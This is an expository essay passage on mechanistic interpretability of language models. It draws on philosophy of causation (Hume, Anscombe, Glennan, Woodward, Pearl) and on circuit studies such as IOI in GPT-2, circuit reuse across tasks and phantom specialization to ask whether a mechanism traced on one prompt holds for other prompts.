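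This easily separated prompts from different tasks. A dataset of IOI and sequence-completion prompts for GPT-2 produced seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% in random groups. The circuits for these groups matched the division between variants less well. In four of the seven cases, different circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups showed such a division in two cases.

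For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more structured than random ones. So the method detects the clearest differences between mechanisms but has trouble with partial ones, which are much more common. When comparing variants, the researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because an automatic criterion divided the prompts too finely. They describe the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, not definitive mechanisms, and acknowledge that their choice of clustering method affects the results.

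### Where does a family end?

Both studies thus depend on choices about what to compare and how finely. Franco and colleagues' groups overlapped more when the lists contained only heads and MLP layers, and were more distinct when the lists included connections and signals. The clustering method merges traces step by step until one group is left, so the researcher chooses how many groups to keep. Stopping early enough makes every prompt its own family, which is close to the first view, while continuing to the end puts the whole task in one family, as in the second view.

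Franco and colleagues reply to part of this. They think the finer lists are more informative because the same heads can appear in two traces but send different information between them, as the name mover shows. That is a good reason to include the signals when explaining how the model finds the right name, but the coarser list may be enough for deciding which heads to remove to stop the model naming anyone.

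The Jaccard measure also counts a strong signal and one that barely met the threshold equally, and it is symmetric, although a circuit often transfers in only one direction. Rai and colleagues found a median edge similarity of 0.45 between circuits that failed to transfer either way, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.54 for those that transferred both ways. For circuits of equal size, these figures mean that about 62%, 71% and 70% of the edges were the same. Edge overlap therefore gave some indication of complete failure, but it could not distinguish one-way from two-way transfer. To show that a family based on Jaccard distance shares a working mechanism, someone has to test a circuit from one member on the others.

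Representative circuits are also limited because each is still the trace of one prompt. The two sentences about Justin and Kelly differ in wording, punctuation and objects as well as name order. The clusters show that name order matters across many GPT-2 prompts, but the detailed explanation involving "second item in a parallel pair" comes from comparing these two traces. A test of name order alone would swap the names in one sentence and keep the rest the same. Franco and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee that the representative's total distance to the group is at most twice that of the best possible list of parts, including lists that match no real prompt. This limits how untypical the representative can be overall, but the model may still process a particular prompt in the group differently.

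Rai and colleagues leave open whether researchers can tell which family a new prompt belongs to without tracing it. In GPT-2 Small, the order of the names in an IOI sentence helps to predict its family, and in Pythia-160M the wording does. Franco and colleagues found no such predictor for English IOI sentences in Gemma-2 2B, so a researcher would have to trace a new sentence before knowing which earlier traces help to explain it.

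## Whether a cause in one case depends on a general regularity

A researcher who traces a new IOI sentence in Gemma can conclude that certain signals caused the model's answer, even without knowing which earlier sentences the new one resembles. Philosophers disagree about whether such a conclusion could be true if no other case followed the same pattern. Glennan calls the two sides generalists and singularists. A generalist thinks heating some butter last night caused it to melt because there is a general law that heated butter melts. A singularist thinks the single case is basic, and the law is true only because it describes many single cases.

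### Laws behind single cases

The generalist view goes back to David Hume, whose definition of a cause Hitchcock quotes in *The Mishap of Reichenbach Fall* (1995). Under this definition, one object causes another if the second follows the first, and objects like the second always follow objects like the first. For example, one billiard ball makes another move if it hits the other, the other then starts to move, and balls generally move when something hits them.

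Hume required a pattern for two reasons. He thought we never perceive a necessary connection in a single collision, so without a pattern we could not recognise the collision as a cause. Patterns also let us predict and control events. Both reasons concern what we can know and do, so they do not show that a one-off cause is impossible.

Beyond the existence of a pattern, Hempel required a deduction of the event from laws and particular facts. A network's full computation provides such a deduction for every output, but a valid deduction can include irrelevant facts. Glennan mentions Henry Kyburg's example of someone who puts a hex on some salt and then dissolves it in water. If all hexed salt dissolves in water, we can deduce that this salt dissolved, but the hex, like the chalk on Hitchcock's cue ball, had nothing to do with the result.

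Donald Davidson took a more moderate position in 1967. He agreed that we can know one event caused another without knowing any law, but he thought some law must still cover the two events. A neural network meets this condition almost trivially, because rerunning a prompt gives the same logits. That regularity covers the "Austin" answer even if the model processes every other city differently, so Davidson's condition holds for every trace, whichever view of traces is right.

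### Single cases first

In her 1971 lecture *Causality and determination*, Anscombe rejects the assumption that causing an effect means making it necessary. She thought the common feature of all causes is that their effects derive from them, as a child derives from its parents. Steward (2022) explains that Anscombe was also criticizing Hume, who denied that logic connects causes to effects but, in her opinion, never questioned the idea that causing is a kind of necessitating.

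Glennan illustrates her position with the birth of Athena, who in Greek myth springs from Zeus's head after Hephaestus splits it with an axe. The story is false, but it makes sense. An axe blow could have caused this one birth even though axe blows to the head do not generally produce children.

Curt Ducasse had defended a similar position in 1926. He argued that we observe a cause when we see that one change was the only one to occur just before another, in its immediate surroundings. Glennan considers this definition inadequate, and neural networks illustrate one problem with it. Hundreds of features can be active at a single text token, so a feature is unlikely to be the only candidate cause, and researchers have to intervene on the features to find out which ones matter.

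On Glennan's version of singularism, two events are causally connected when a mechanism links them, and a mechanism is a particular thing that operates at a particular place and time. For example, the generalisation that caffeine generally makes people more active is true because of what happens in each body on each occasion. Craver, in *Stuart Glennan, The New Mechanical Philosophy*, a review of Glennan's later book, reports that the book takes the same position. One event's production of another is singular and fundamental, and general claims about production sum up many such cases.

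Glennan defines mechanisms partly by generalisations about how their parts interact, so one could object that the general claims seem to come first. He replies that each of these generalisations holds because of a smaller mechanism inside the parts. This reply doesn't cover interactions with no smaller mechanism behind them. For those, he sees three possibilities: the interaction is only an instance of a pattern, a law governs it, or one event simply determines the other and any pattern results from many such cases.

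Glennan prefers the last of the three possibilities because it best fits his account of mechanisms, but he accepts that all three are consistent with everything we observe. Defenders of laws reply that without laws the order in nature would have no explanation. A singularist can answer that events might fit a pattern without happening because of it. We could even have lived in a world where causes determined their effects but never in the same way twice, which Glennan calls a "higgledy-piggledy world", a phrase he takes from Adrian Heathcote and David Armstrong.

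Unlike that world, a neural network is regular at its lowest level, because a computer chip adds and multiplies numbers in the same way every time. Regular arithmetic can still produce a feature that raises an answer's logit on one prompt and lowers it on another. Settling the dispute about fundamental laws would therefore not show whether generalisations about features hold.

### Must a mechanism be regular?

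The new mechanists have had a similar disagreement about their own definition. Machamer, Darden and Craver required a mechanism to produce regular changes. James Bogen objected in 2005 that a mechanism can produce an effect without producing it regularly. Synapses support his point. Many of them release no neurotransmitter most times a signal arrives, but when one does, the signal still caused the release.

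Holly Andersen defended the requirement that mechanisms be regular in 2012 by making it more flexible. On her account, mechanisms can be regular to different degrees and in different parts of their operation. But she thinks they need some regularity, because otherwise we could not distinguish a mechanism from the causal processes around it, and mechanisms could not support the generalisations that scientists use in explanations.

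Andersen's approach suits the name mover head that Franco and colleagues compared across two indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, because the head's copying is more regular than its search for the name. Asking only whether the whole mechanism is regular would hide this difference.

The Understanding Society blog post *mechanisms singular and general* (2018) applies the requirement to chains of events. Each link in a one-off chain may be a repeatable mechanism, such as a steel frame losing strength when twisted, but the post denies that the links add up to a larger mechanism. In some nuclear reactor failures, a sticking valve cuts off the cooling fluid, and the fuel overheats and melts. The post counts this whole sequence as a mechanism because investigators have found it in a range of accidents.

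On this account, the trace of a prompt contains mechanisms but is a mechanism only if the same chain occurs on other prompts. Glennan would call a chain that never recurs an ephemeral mechanism. The disagreement is mainly about the word "mechanism", because both sides accept that the individual links can recur even though the whole chain may not.

### A general model with the values of one case

A third approach, which James Woodward and Judea Pearl developed, uses the same model for general and singular claims. The model has a variable for each part's state and an equation for how each variable depends on its direct causes. Glennan uses a toilet as an example. Pulling the handle pulls a chain, which opens a valve at the bottom of the tank, and the water runs out. To find out what would have happened if the chain had broken, we cut the link between the chain and the valve in the model and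 calculate that the tank would have stayed full.

The equations are general because they describe what the toilet does on any occasion. A singular claim adds the actual values on one occasion, when somebody pulled the handle, the chain was intact, and the tank emptied. For a network, the equations come from the weights, and the actual values are the activations on one prompt.

Woodward requires a model to be *modular*, meaning that it must be possible in principle to change one variable without changing the equations for the others. Attribution graphs meet this condition only because the researchers freeze the attention patterns. Otherwise a change to one feature could alter the edges between others. A model that also includes the attention scores as variables avoids the problem, because its equations stay the same and only the values change.

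In 2005 Joseph Halpern and Pearl used such models to define *actual causation*, the relation that a singular causal claim describes. On the simplest account, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Their definition also covers cases where the outcome would have occurred anyway. Roughly, the event counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after we set certain other variables to different values, with restrictions on which settings are allowed.

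### Are there two kinds of causal claim?

The division into singular and general claims may be too simple. Hitchcock pointed out that general claims cannot just summarise singular ones, since they allow exceptions and can be true without any instances, as in the uranium example. Ellery Eells concluded that the two kinds of claim can be true or false independently of each other. By contrast, Daniel Hausman argued in 2005 that there is one causal relation, which holds between particular events, and that general claims are generalisations about it.

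Elliott Sober defended the division in 1984 with another golf example, in which a squirrel kicks a putt off course but an unlikely bounce off an acorn sends the ball into the hole. Glennan thinks the example confuses two distinctions. One is between kinds of events and particular events. The other is between *producing* an effect, as the squirrel did when it set the ball on its final path, and *making a difference* to it.

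Production and difference-making can each hold in a single case, and either can hold without the other. If a driver fails to brake and hits the car in front, the failure made a difference to the collision but did not produce it, because a failure to act is not an event that can push anything. By contrast, each soldier in a firing squad may produce a fatal wound without making a difference to whether the prisoner dies. So for any evidence from a network, we have to ask whether it concerns one prompt or many, and whether it concerns production or difference-making.

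### A feature that helps on most prompts

Suppose that a feature is active on 100 prompts about athletes. On 90 of them it raises the logit of the correct answer by 1, and on the other 10 it lowers it by 2. Its average effect is

(90 × 1 + 10 × (−2)) / 100 = +0.7.

"This feature promotes the correct answer" is then true of these prompts in general but false of ten of them. The generalisation gives the wrong sign for those ten, which are the prompts on which this feature is most likely to cause a mistake.

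Fixed weights can produce both results. Suppose the feature always adds 1 directly to the logit. On ten prompts it also helps to activate a second feature, which lowers the logit by 3. The total effect is then

effect = 1 − 3*c*,

where *c* is 1 on prompts where the second feature becomes active in this way and 0 on the others.

The direct edge from the feature to the answer has a value of +1 on all 100 prompts. This supports the claim that the feature contributed 1 to the logit through the direct route. The claim is still true on the ten unusual prompts, although the feature's total effect there is negative. A full graph of one of those prompts would also contain the route through the second feature, unless pruning had removed it.

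Researchers can measure a part's total effect on one prompt by switching the part off, which is called an *ablation*. Switching the feature off and recalculating everything after it lowers the logit by 1 on one of the 90 prompts and raises it by 2 on one of the other ten. Each experiment supports a singular claim about its own prompt.

The average of +0.7 supports a general claim about this set of prompts, but like the averages behind the IOI circuit, it can hide differences between prompts. It also depends on which prompts the researchers include. If a share *p* of the prompts is of the unusual kind, the average is 1 − 3*p*, which is zero when a third of the prompts are unusual and −0.5 when half are. Researchers could therefore reverse the general claim by choosing different prompts, without any change in the feature's effect on each prompt.

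The ten unusual prompts are no problem for a singularist, for whom each effect is a fact about its own prompt. A generalist who wants one law for all 100 has to find the condition *c*. Woodward's approach also requires *c*, but its main result is the equation, from which the two effects follow in different circumstances.

### Two features when one would be enough

The firing squad has a close parallel in a network. Suppose that a target feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1.0, and that two earlier features, A and B, each supply 1.2. If researchers switch off either one, the other still supplies 1.2 and the target stays active. The target becomes inactive only if they switch off both.

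The two edges of 1.2 are evidence that A and B both contributed, while the single ablations suggest that neither made a difference to whether the target was active. Both claims can be true, but someone who relied only on the ablations might conclude that neither feature mattered, and could not then explain why the target was active.

David Lewis's theory of causation begins with the condition that an effect depends on a cause only if the effect would not have occurred without it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal interpretability, quotes this condition. The target's activity does not depend on A or on B in this sense. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition does count A as a cause, because if we set B to zero, the target is active with A and inactive without it. B is a cause by the same reasoning. Under Halpern's 2015 revision of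 the definition, A and B together are the cause, and neither is a cause alone.

The result also depends on how we describe the effect. Above its threshold, a feature's activation equals its input, so switching off A lowers the target's activation from 2.4 to 1.2. A made no difference if the effect is that the target was active, but a large difference if the effect is that its activation was 2.4.

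Something similar happened in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads took over when the name movers were ablated. In the firing squad everyone shoots, whereas most of the backup heads contributed much less while the name movers were working. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by comparing each head's contribution in the intact network with its contribution after the ablation.

Medicine also needs two kinds of evidence. According to Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, an autopsy can establish that a heart attack caused a death only with evidence that a biological mechanism links the two and evidence that the heart attack made a difference. They take this as a problem for singularism. Glennan disagrees, because both kinds of evidence can concern one patient. If sepsis was already causing several of a patient's organs to fail, the heart attack may have made no difference, even though heart attacks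 can kill. Edge weights resemble the evidence of a mechanism, and ablations resemble the evidence that the cause made a difference.

### Can researchers test what would have happened?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about claims that concern a single prompt. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses Pearl's causal hierarchy to determine which claims a study's evidence can support. The hierarchy rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals, and evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher one.

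Their main example is refusal. If researchers can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, this shows an association, but the layer may have no part in producing refusals. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this intervention is evidence that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested. It doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism or that the change has the same effect on new kinds of prompt. A counterfactual claim is about one particular prompt, for example that a specific change in the activations would have made the model refuse a harmful request it complied with.

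In a pilot study, the team compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Many of these mismatches may be matters of style, because the team judged the claims partly by assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder. The team attributes the pattern to the field's young vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

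Counterfactual claims are singular claims, and Joshi and colleagues describe them as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They start from Pearl's three-step method. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have answered if layer 5 had had its activations for "The Colosseum is in". First we use what happened to infer any hidden factors behind this run (*abduction*). Then we change layer 5 (*action*). Finally we calculate the new output with the hidden factors held fixed (*prediction*). *Activation patching*, the standard experiment, replaces activations from one run with activations from another. According to Joshi and colleagues, it carries out the action but lacks the structural model that the other two steps need.

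This argument is much stronger for patients than for networks, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates the ladder in terms of potential outcomes, the results a person would have with a treatment and without it, and moves from marginal outcomes to joint and individualised ones. A clinical trial can estimate only how a group does with the treatment and how a similar group does without it. If the 100 prompts in the earlier example were patients, a trial could estimate the average of +0.7 without revealing that the treatment harmed ten of them.

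For one forward pass, researchers can observe both outcomes. Whoever runs the model has the weights and the prompt, so there are no hidden factors to infer. The network's own operations specify how each later activation depends on the earlier ones, so the network provides its own structural model. To make the prediction, one runs the remaining layers. Mueller and colleagues define the *indirect effect* of a part in the same way, for a single input:

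IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂)).

Here *x* is the prompt, *z* is the part's activation, *z*₁ is its actual value, *z*₂ is the value the researchers give it, and *m* is a measure of the output, such as a logit. Each term comes from one run on the same prompt.

For example, Joshi and colleagues place on the top rung the claim that a set of components was necessary for an output, meaning that ablating the components on this prompt would have changed the output. Researchers can test that by ablating them on this prompt. The paper leaves open when activation patching answers a counterfactual question correctly. Patching does so for a single forward pass and a change that we specify as numbers, apart from small rounding differences.

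The paper's caution is justified in other cases, for example when a program draws the answer at random. Suppose that a model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%, the program draws "basketball", and an ablation would have reduced the probability to 40%. Whether the program would still have drawn "basketball" depends on how it turns a random number between 0 and 1 into a word. If the words keep a fixed order and "basketball" comes first, the original number was below 0.65, and it would have to be below 0.40 to give the same word again. The chance of this is 0.40/0.65, or about 62%. But if the program always puts the most probable word first, and the ablation raises "football" to 50%, "basketball" then covers the numbers from 0.50 to 0.90. The original number would give "basketball" again only if it was between 0.50 and 0.65, and the chance of this is 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. Researchers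 therefore can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the program would have drawn the same word, but they can check if the program has saved the random number.

Claims about concepts are also harder to test than claims about numbers. "If the model had not represented Texas, it would not have answered 'Austin'" does not specify what should replace the Texas activity. Researchers could replace it with zero, an average over many prompts, or the activity for another state, and each choice might change the output differently. They also have to choose whether to freeze the attention patterns. Joshi and colleagues are right that a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed, and many claims about traces do not.

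They also warn that a counterfactual about one prompt does not generalise to others without further assumptions. For a network, this is a bigger problem than testing the counterfactual, because one extra run can show what a change does on one prompt. A claim about all prompts of a kind depends on which prompts the researchers have tested.

### What this means for the three views

Singularism gives the most support to the view that a trace explains only one output. If Anscombe or Glennan is right, a claim about the cause of "Austin" can be true even if no other prompt works the same way. Bogen's position also supports this view, since he allows a mechanism to work irregularly. But singularism does not imply that the mechanism is rare. A singularist can accept that the model names every state capital by the same method, while holding that this general fact depends on what happens on each prompt.

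Hume's and Hempel's positions, and the definition by Machamer, Darden and Craver, fit better with the view that a trace shows one run of a stable mechanism. To explain "Austin" by the Texas features, a generalist needs a pattern that connects features like these to answers like this one, and one prompt cannot establish that pattern. Davidson's condition is easier to meet, so someone who thinks the trace explains only one output could agree with him.

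Woodward's and Pearl's approaches fit most naturally with the view that mechanisms belong to families of prompts. A generalisation about two features can be useful if it holds over some range of conditions, and the prompts within that range form a family. In the athlete example, the prompts where *c* is 0 form one family and those where *c* is 1 form another. Finding the size of each family requires experiments. If *c* were 0 on every prompt that people are likely to write, there would be one family, and the feature would work the same way across the whole task. Andersen's flexible requirement allows for the same range of results, because some parts of a mechanism can be regular across a whole task and others only within a family.

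## Whether a mechanism found on one prompt holds for others

Suppose researchers trace the Dallas prompt and find features for Texas on the path to "Austin". When they then ask for the capital of the state containing Oakland, the model answers "Sacramento", and the new trace has features for California where the old one had features for Texas. To say that the mechanism recurred, the researchers need a standard for when two traces show the same mechanism. They also need to know how strongly two matching traces support a claim about Chicago, Miami and a few hundred other cities.

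### What makes two mechanisms the same

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks a similar question about different models. If researchers find a circuit in GPT-2, what would it mean for another model to have the same one? Trott lists five ways two circuits could correspond. At minimum, their parts would perform the same function. The parts could also sit at similar depths in the network, interact with other parts in similar ways, emerge at a similar point in training, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights.

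As a test case, Trott examined attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding text token in Pythia, a family of small open models, using four model sizes with nine random seeds each. In nearly all of the models, this kind of attention appeared after about two billion text tokens of training. The position of the heads varied much more than the timing, so different parts can play the same role in different models.

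Comparing two prompts in one model is simpler, because both use the same weights and every head is in the same place. It is still useful to check whether the two traces have the same components, the same connections between components, or parts that play the same roles.

These standards can disagree. In the two indirect object identification (IOI) sentences that Franco and colleagues compared, the same name mover head played the same role, copying the answer, but it received different signals from earlier heads. With feature splitting, the role stays the same while the component changes. Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature promoted that word on all twelve.

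The standard for saying that a mechanism holds for other prompts depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to stop a behaviour by removing a head needs that head to recur across prompts, but someone who wants to predict the model's answers can rely on recurring roles, even if different features fill them.

### Components that recur on every task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often components recur across prompts. They used five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about a colour mentioned in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each task they took 1,000 prompts and found a separate circuit for each one. They paired the prompt with a slightly altered one that has a different answer, estimated how much each component contributed to the difference,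 and took the top 10% of components as the circuit. They used two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and applied each to coarse and fine components. The coarse components were whole attention heads and MLP layers (234 to 1,188 per model), and the fine ones were single MLP neurons (at least 229,376 per model).

They then collected the parts that appear in at least half of a task's circuits. If *S* is this shared set and *C*ᵢ is the circuit for prompt *i*, the task's reuse is

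reuse = average over *i* of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|.

For example, if a prompt's circuit has 20 parts and 17 of them are in the shared set, that prompt contributes 0.85. To test whether the shared set is specific to its task, the researchers switched it off and measured how much accuracy fell on 200 new prompts. They also measured the average fall on the same task when they switched off the shared sets of the other five tasks. The difference between the two is the *specificity gap*.

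| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Many of the same attention heads and MLP layers recur across a task's prompts, but switching off the heads and layers that recur for another task does almost as much damage as switching off the task's own. Switching off the neurons shared across a task's prompts damages that task far more than others, but those neurons make up only a few percent of the circuit for any one prompt. That is still more than chance would produce, because if each circuit were an independent random tenth of the network, almost no neuron would appear in half of them.

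Reuse of coarse parts is high partly because there are few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 heads, so a circuit of 10% contains about 23 parts. With EAP-IG, more than nine-tenths of the shared sets in the Gemma models consisted of MLP layers. If all 23 parts were MLP layers, the circuits for any two prompts would share at least 20 parts, whatever the model was doing.

On five of the six tasks, switching off the heads and MLP layers in the shared set reduced accuracy more than switching off a random set of the same size and kind. On the sixth, Boolean logic, the same parts recurred, but switching them off made little extra difference. Frequent recurrence therefore does not show that a part is important.

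When Li and Subramani switched off only the parts that distinguished one task's circuit from another's, the first task usually suffered no more than the rest. Addition was an exception. Switching off the parts exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This fits the finding that addition depends on its own lookup-table features, and suggests that arithmetic may be an unusually good subject for circuit research.

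The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23 at the coarse level, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks were more alike, at 0.56. A difference between two studies' circuits may therefore come from their methods.

Attribution graphs use features, so the closest comparison is a smaller test on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. The features recurred only slightly more often than neurons and were about as specific to their tasks. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one model, and feature splitting could explain some of the low recurrence.

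If two prompts about capitals depend on the same MLP layers, that is weak evidence of a mechanism for naming capitals, since a prompt about addition might depend on those layers too. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the shared sets of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Li and Subramani suggest that such layers do general work that many tasks need, such as storing facts. If so, we learn something true about the model from the overlap, but not how it carries out any particular task.

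### A circuit that works where its algorithm should fail

People often describe a circuit by the algorithm it carries out, which is a claim about roles. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of claim on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The supposed algorithm discards the repeated name, so the tests used sentences that repeat both names. In one, John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and the model must predict who John gives a drink to. The algorithm would discard both names, leaving no answer. In another, "Mary" appears three times, so a rule that discards the most frequent name would output "John".

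The model still preferred "Mary". With both names repeated, her name led by 2.12 in logit on average, which makes it about eight times as probable as "John". The original circuit on its own did even better than the model:

| Sentences | Lead in the full model | Lead in the original circuit | Lead in a circuit found for these sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
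| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit succeeded because of how the researchers tested it. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the activity on every path outside it with an average. Only "John" repeats in the original sentences, so the circuit includes the paths that carry information from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such paths for "Mary". In the test, those heads therefore could not detect that "Mary" was repeated too. They marked only "John" for suppression, and the circuit gave the right answer with too much confidence. The team calls this *S2 Hacking*, after their label for the second mention of the giver's name. In the full model, several of the same heads attended about equally to both repeated names.

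A researcher who checked only whether the circuit named the right person would have concluded that it worked on the new sentences. Only a comparison with the full model reveals the mistake, because the full model's margin in favor of the right name shrinks on those sentences and the circuit's margin does not.

The team then searched for circuits for the new sentences and found that both contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 or 20 connections for the extra mentions of "Mary". The mechanism therefore recurred with the same components and small additions to the connections between them. The new circuits accounted for less than 80% of the model's lead, so they are incomplete.

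The algorithm did not carry over to the new sentences, however, because both names are repeated in them, and detecting repetition cannot by itself decide between the two. The team found part of the explanation in a head that attends mainly to whichever name came first, but did not work out the rest. Both the model and the circuit did better when "Mary" came before "John". The claim that these heads produce the answer therefore extends to the new sentences, but the claim that the model discards the repeated name does not.

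### Different circuits, same computation

The opposite mistake is to treat different circuits as different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for this mistake by changing the words in a task while keeping the rule for the answer fixed. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target word. The researchers built prompts from four bands of words, grouped by how often they occur in the models' training text, and a control set that mixed the bands. They matched the words for length and used only lower-case ones, because rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised.

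They found circuits with ACDC, a method that starts with the whole network and removes connections one at a time, as long as each removal changes the output by less than a set amount. They ran it on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, in all five conditions, with three fresh samples of prompts for each combination, which gave 75 circuits.

In the four larger models, circuits for rare words contained more connections than circuits for common ones, and circuits from the same band were more alike than circuits from different bands, which suggested some specialisation. But in the largest model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. For circuits of equal size, this means that two circuits shared 56% of their connections if they came from the same band and 54% if they came from different bands. Circuits from the same band therefore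 differed almost as much as circuits from different bands, which a researcher with only one circuit per band could not have known.

To test what the differences did, the team kept the connections that appeared in all five conditions, added those that appeared in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. In the smallest model, which often failed at the task, they helped about 81% as much on the other bands as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that was missing when only the connections common to all five were kept.

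Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. They took the activations at the end of one prompt and put them into the same place in a prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the transferred activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. They call the result *phantom specialization*, meaning structural differences with no matching difference in function.

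The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Someone who relied on one common-word circuit would therefore have been wrong about many prompts with rare words. The researchers plausibly attribute this difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits, plus others. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, the pattern reversed in four of the five models.

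The tests might also fail to detect real differences. To check, the team trained small networks on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the network had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six networks, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in networks this simple.

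### How the test can flatter the circuit

In the same study, accuracy depended heavily on which signals the test preserved. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B but not the one from A to C. An *edge-level* test preserves only what A sends to B, while a *source-level* test preserves everything A sends, including its signal to C. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all conditions both ways. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at the edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at the source level, and the difference was greatest in the largest model, at 0.85.

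In a source-level test, a circuit may seem to carry over to new prompts because most of the network is still running, and connections outside the circuit can produce much of the behavior. In the IOI variants, the test removed paths that the model used, and the circuit again looked better than it should have. A claim that a mechanism holds on other prompts is therefore only as precise as its description of what the test kept and what it replaced.

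The finding that different circuits compute the same thing is limited to one family of small models and to tasks that may have just one solution. The team varied only word frequency and did not test for specialisation at individual positions or among the features inside a component. When Rai and colleagues transferred circuits between variants of the same task, seven pairs failed in both directions, so different circuits sometimes do reflect different mechanisms. Comparing lists of connections cannot replace this transfer test.

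### Why one network can have many circuits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. They then ran each possible sub-network on its own, and 85 gave the correct answer every time.

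A network can also compute XOR through different intermediate steps. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. Or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A", then check whether either is true. For each of the 85 circuits, the team listed the ways to read its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations, and found 536 on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, with 159 different ways of assigning the steps to neurons.

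The problem persisted in other small networks, none of which had exactly one valid reading of its circuits. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the decline stopped at about four functions. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

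The network performs only one computation on each input, but more than one simplified description of it can pass the researchers' tests. For example, features A and B each supply 1.2 to a target with a threshold of 1.0, so either can activate it alone. A method that removes unnecessary connections can remove A if it tests A first, because B keeps the target active, but it then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it removes B and has to keep A. A slight difference between two prompts could change which feature is tested first. The two circuits would then contain different features, even though both features were active and had the same effects on both prompts.

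An attribution graph is less prone to this problem because it assigns an edge to both A and B before pruning. But pruning and grouping also involve choices, and a small change in influence can push a node below the cut-off. Before concluding that two traces show different mechanisms, researchers can check whether they pruned the missing part, and repeat the tracing with a slightly different cut-off.

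Whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do it well. This helps with the question of generality, because two researchers with different circuits can still test their predictions on the same new prompts and see whose fail.

### A test of generality

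Suppose researchers claim that a model names the capital of a city's state by activating features for the state, which then combine with features for the idea of a capital. To test this claim, they first have to define the class of inputs it covers. The class could be every prompt of the form "The capital of the state containing X is", where X is an American city with more than 100,000 people, or it could be broader and include other wordings and countries. Researchers should also specify whether the class includes prompts that the model answers wrongly, since excluding them limits the claim to prompts it answers correctly.

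The researchers then state the mechanism at a fixed level of detail. "These five features will be active" is too strict for a claim about many states, and feature splitting could make it fail even for two cities in Texas. "Some features will contribute to the answer" is too loose to fail. A useful claim between these is that, on each prompt, features that respond to the city's state will be active and the answer will depend on them. A less detailed description recurs more easily, as with Glennan's two descriptions of the First World War, so researchers who choose the level of detail after seeing the results can make any claim hold by removing detail.

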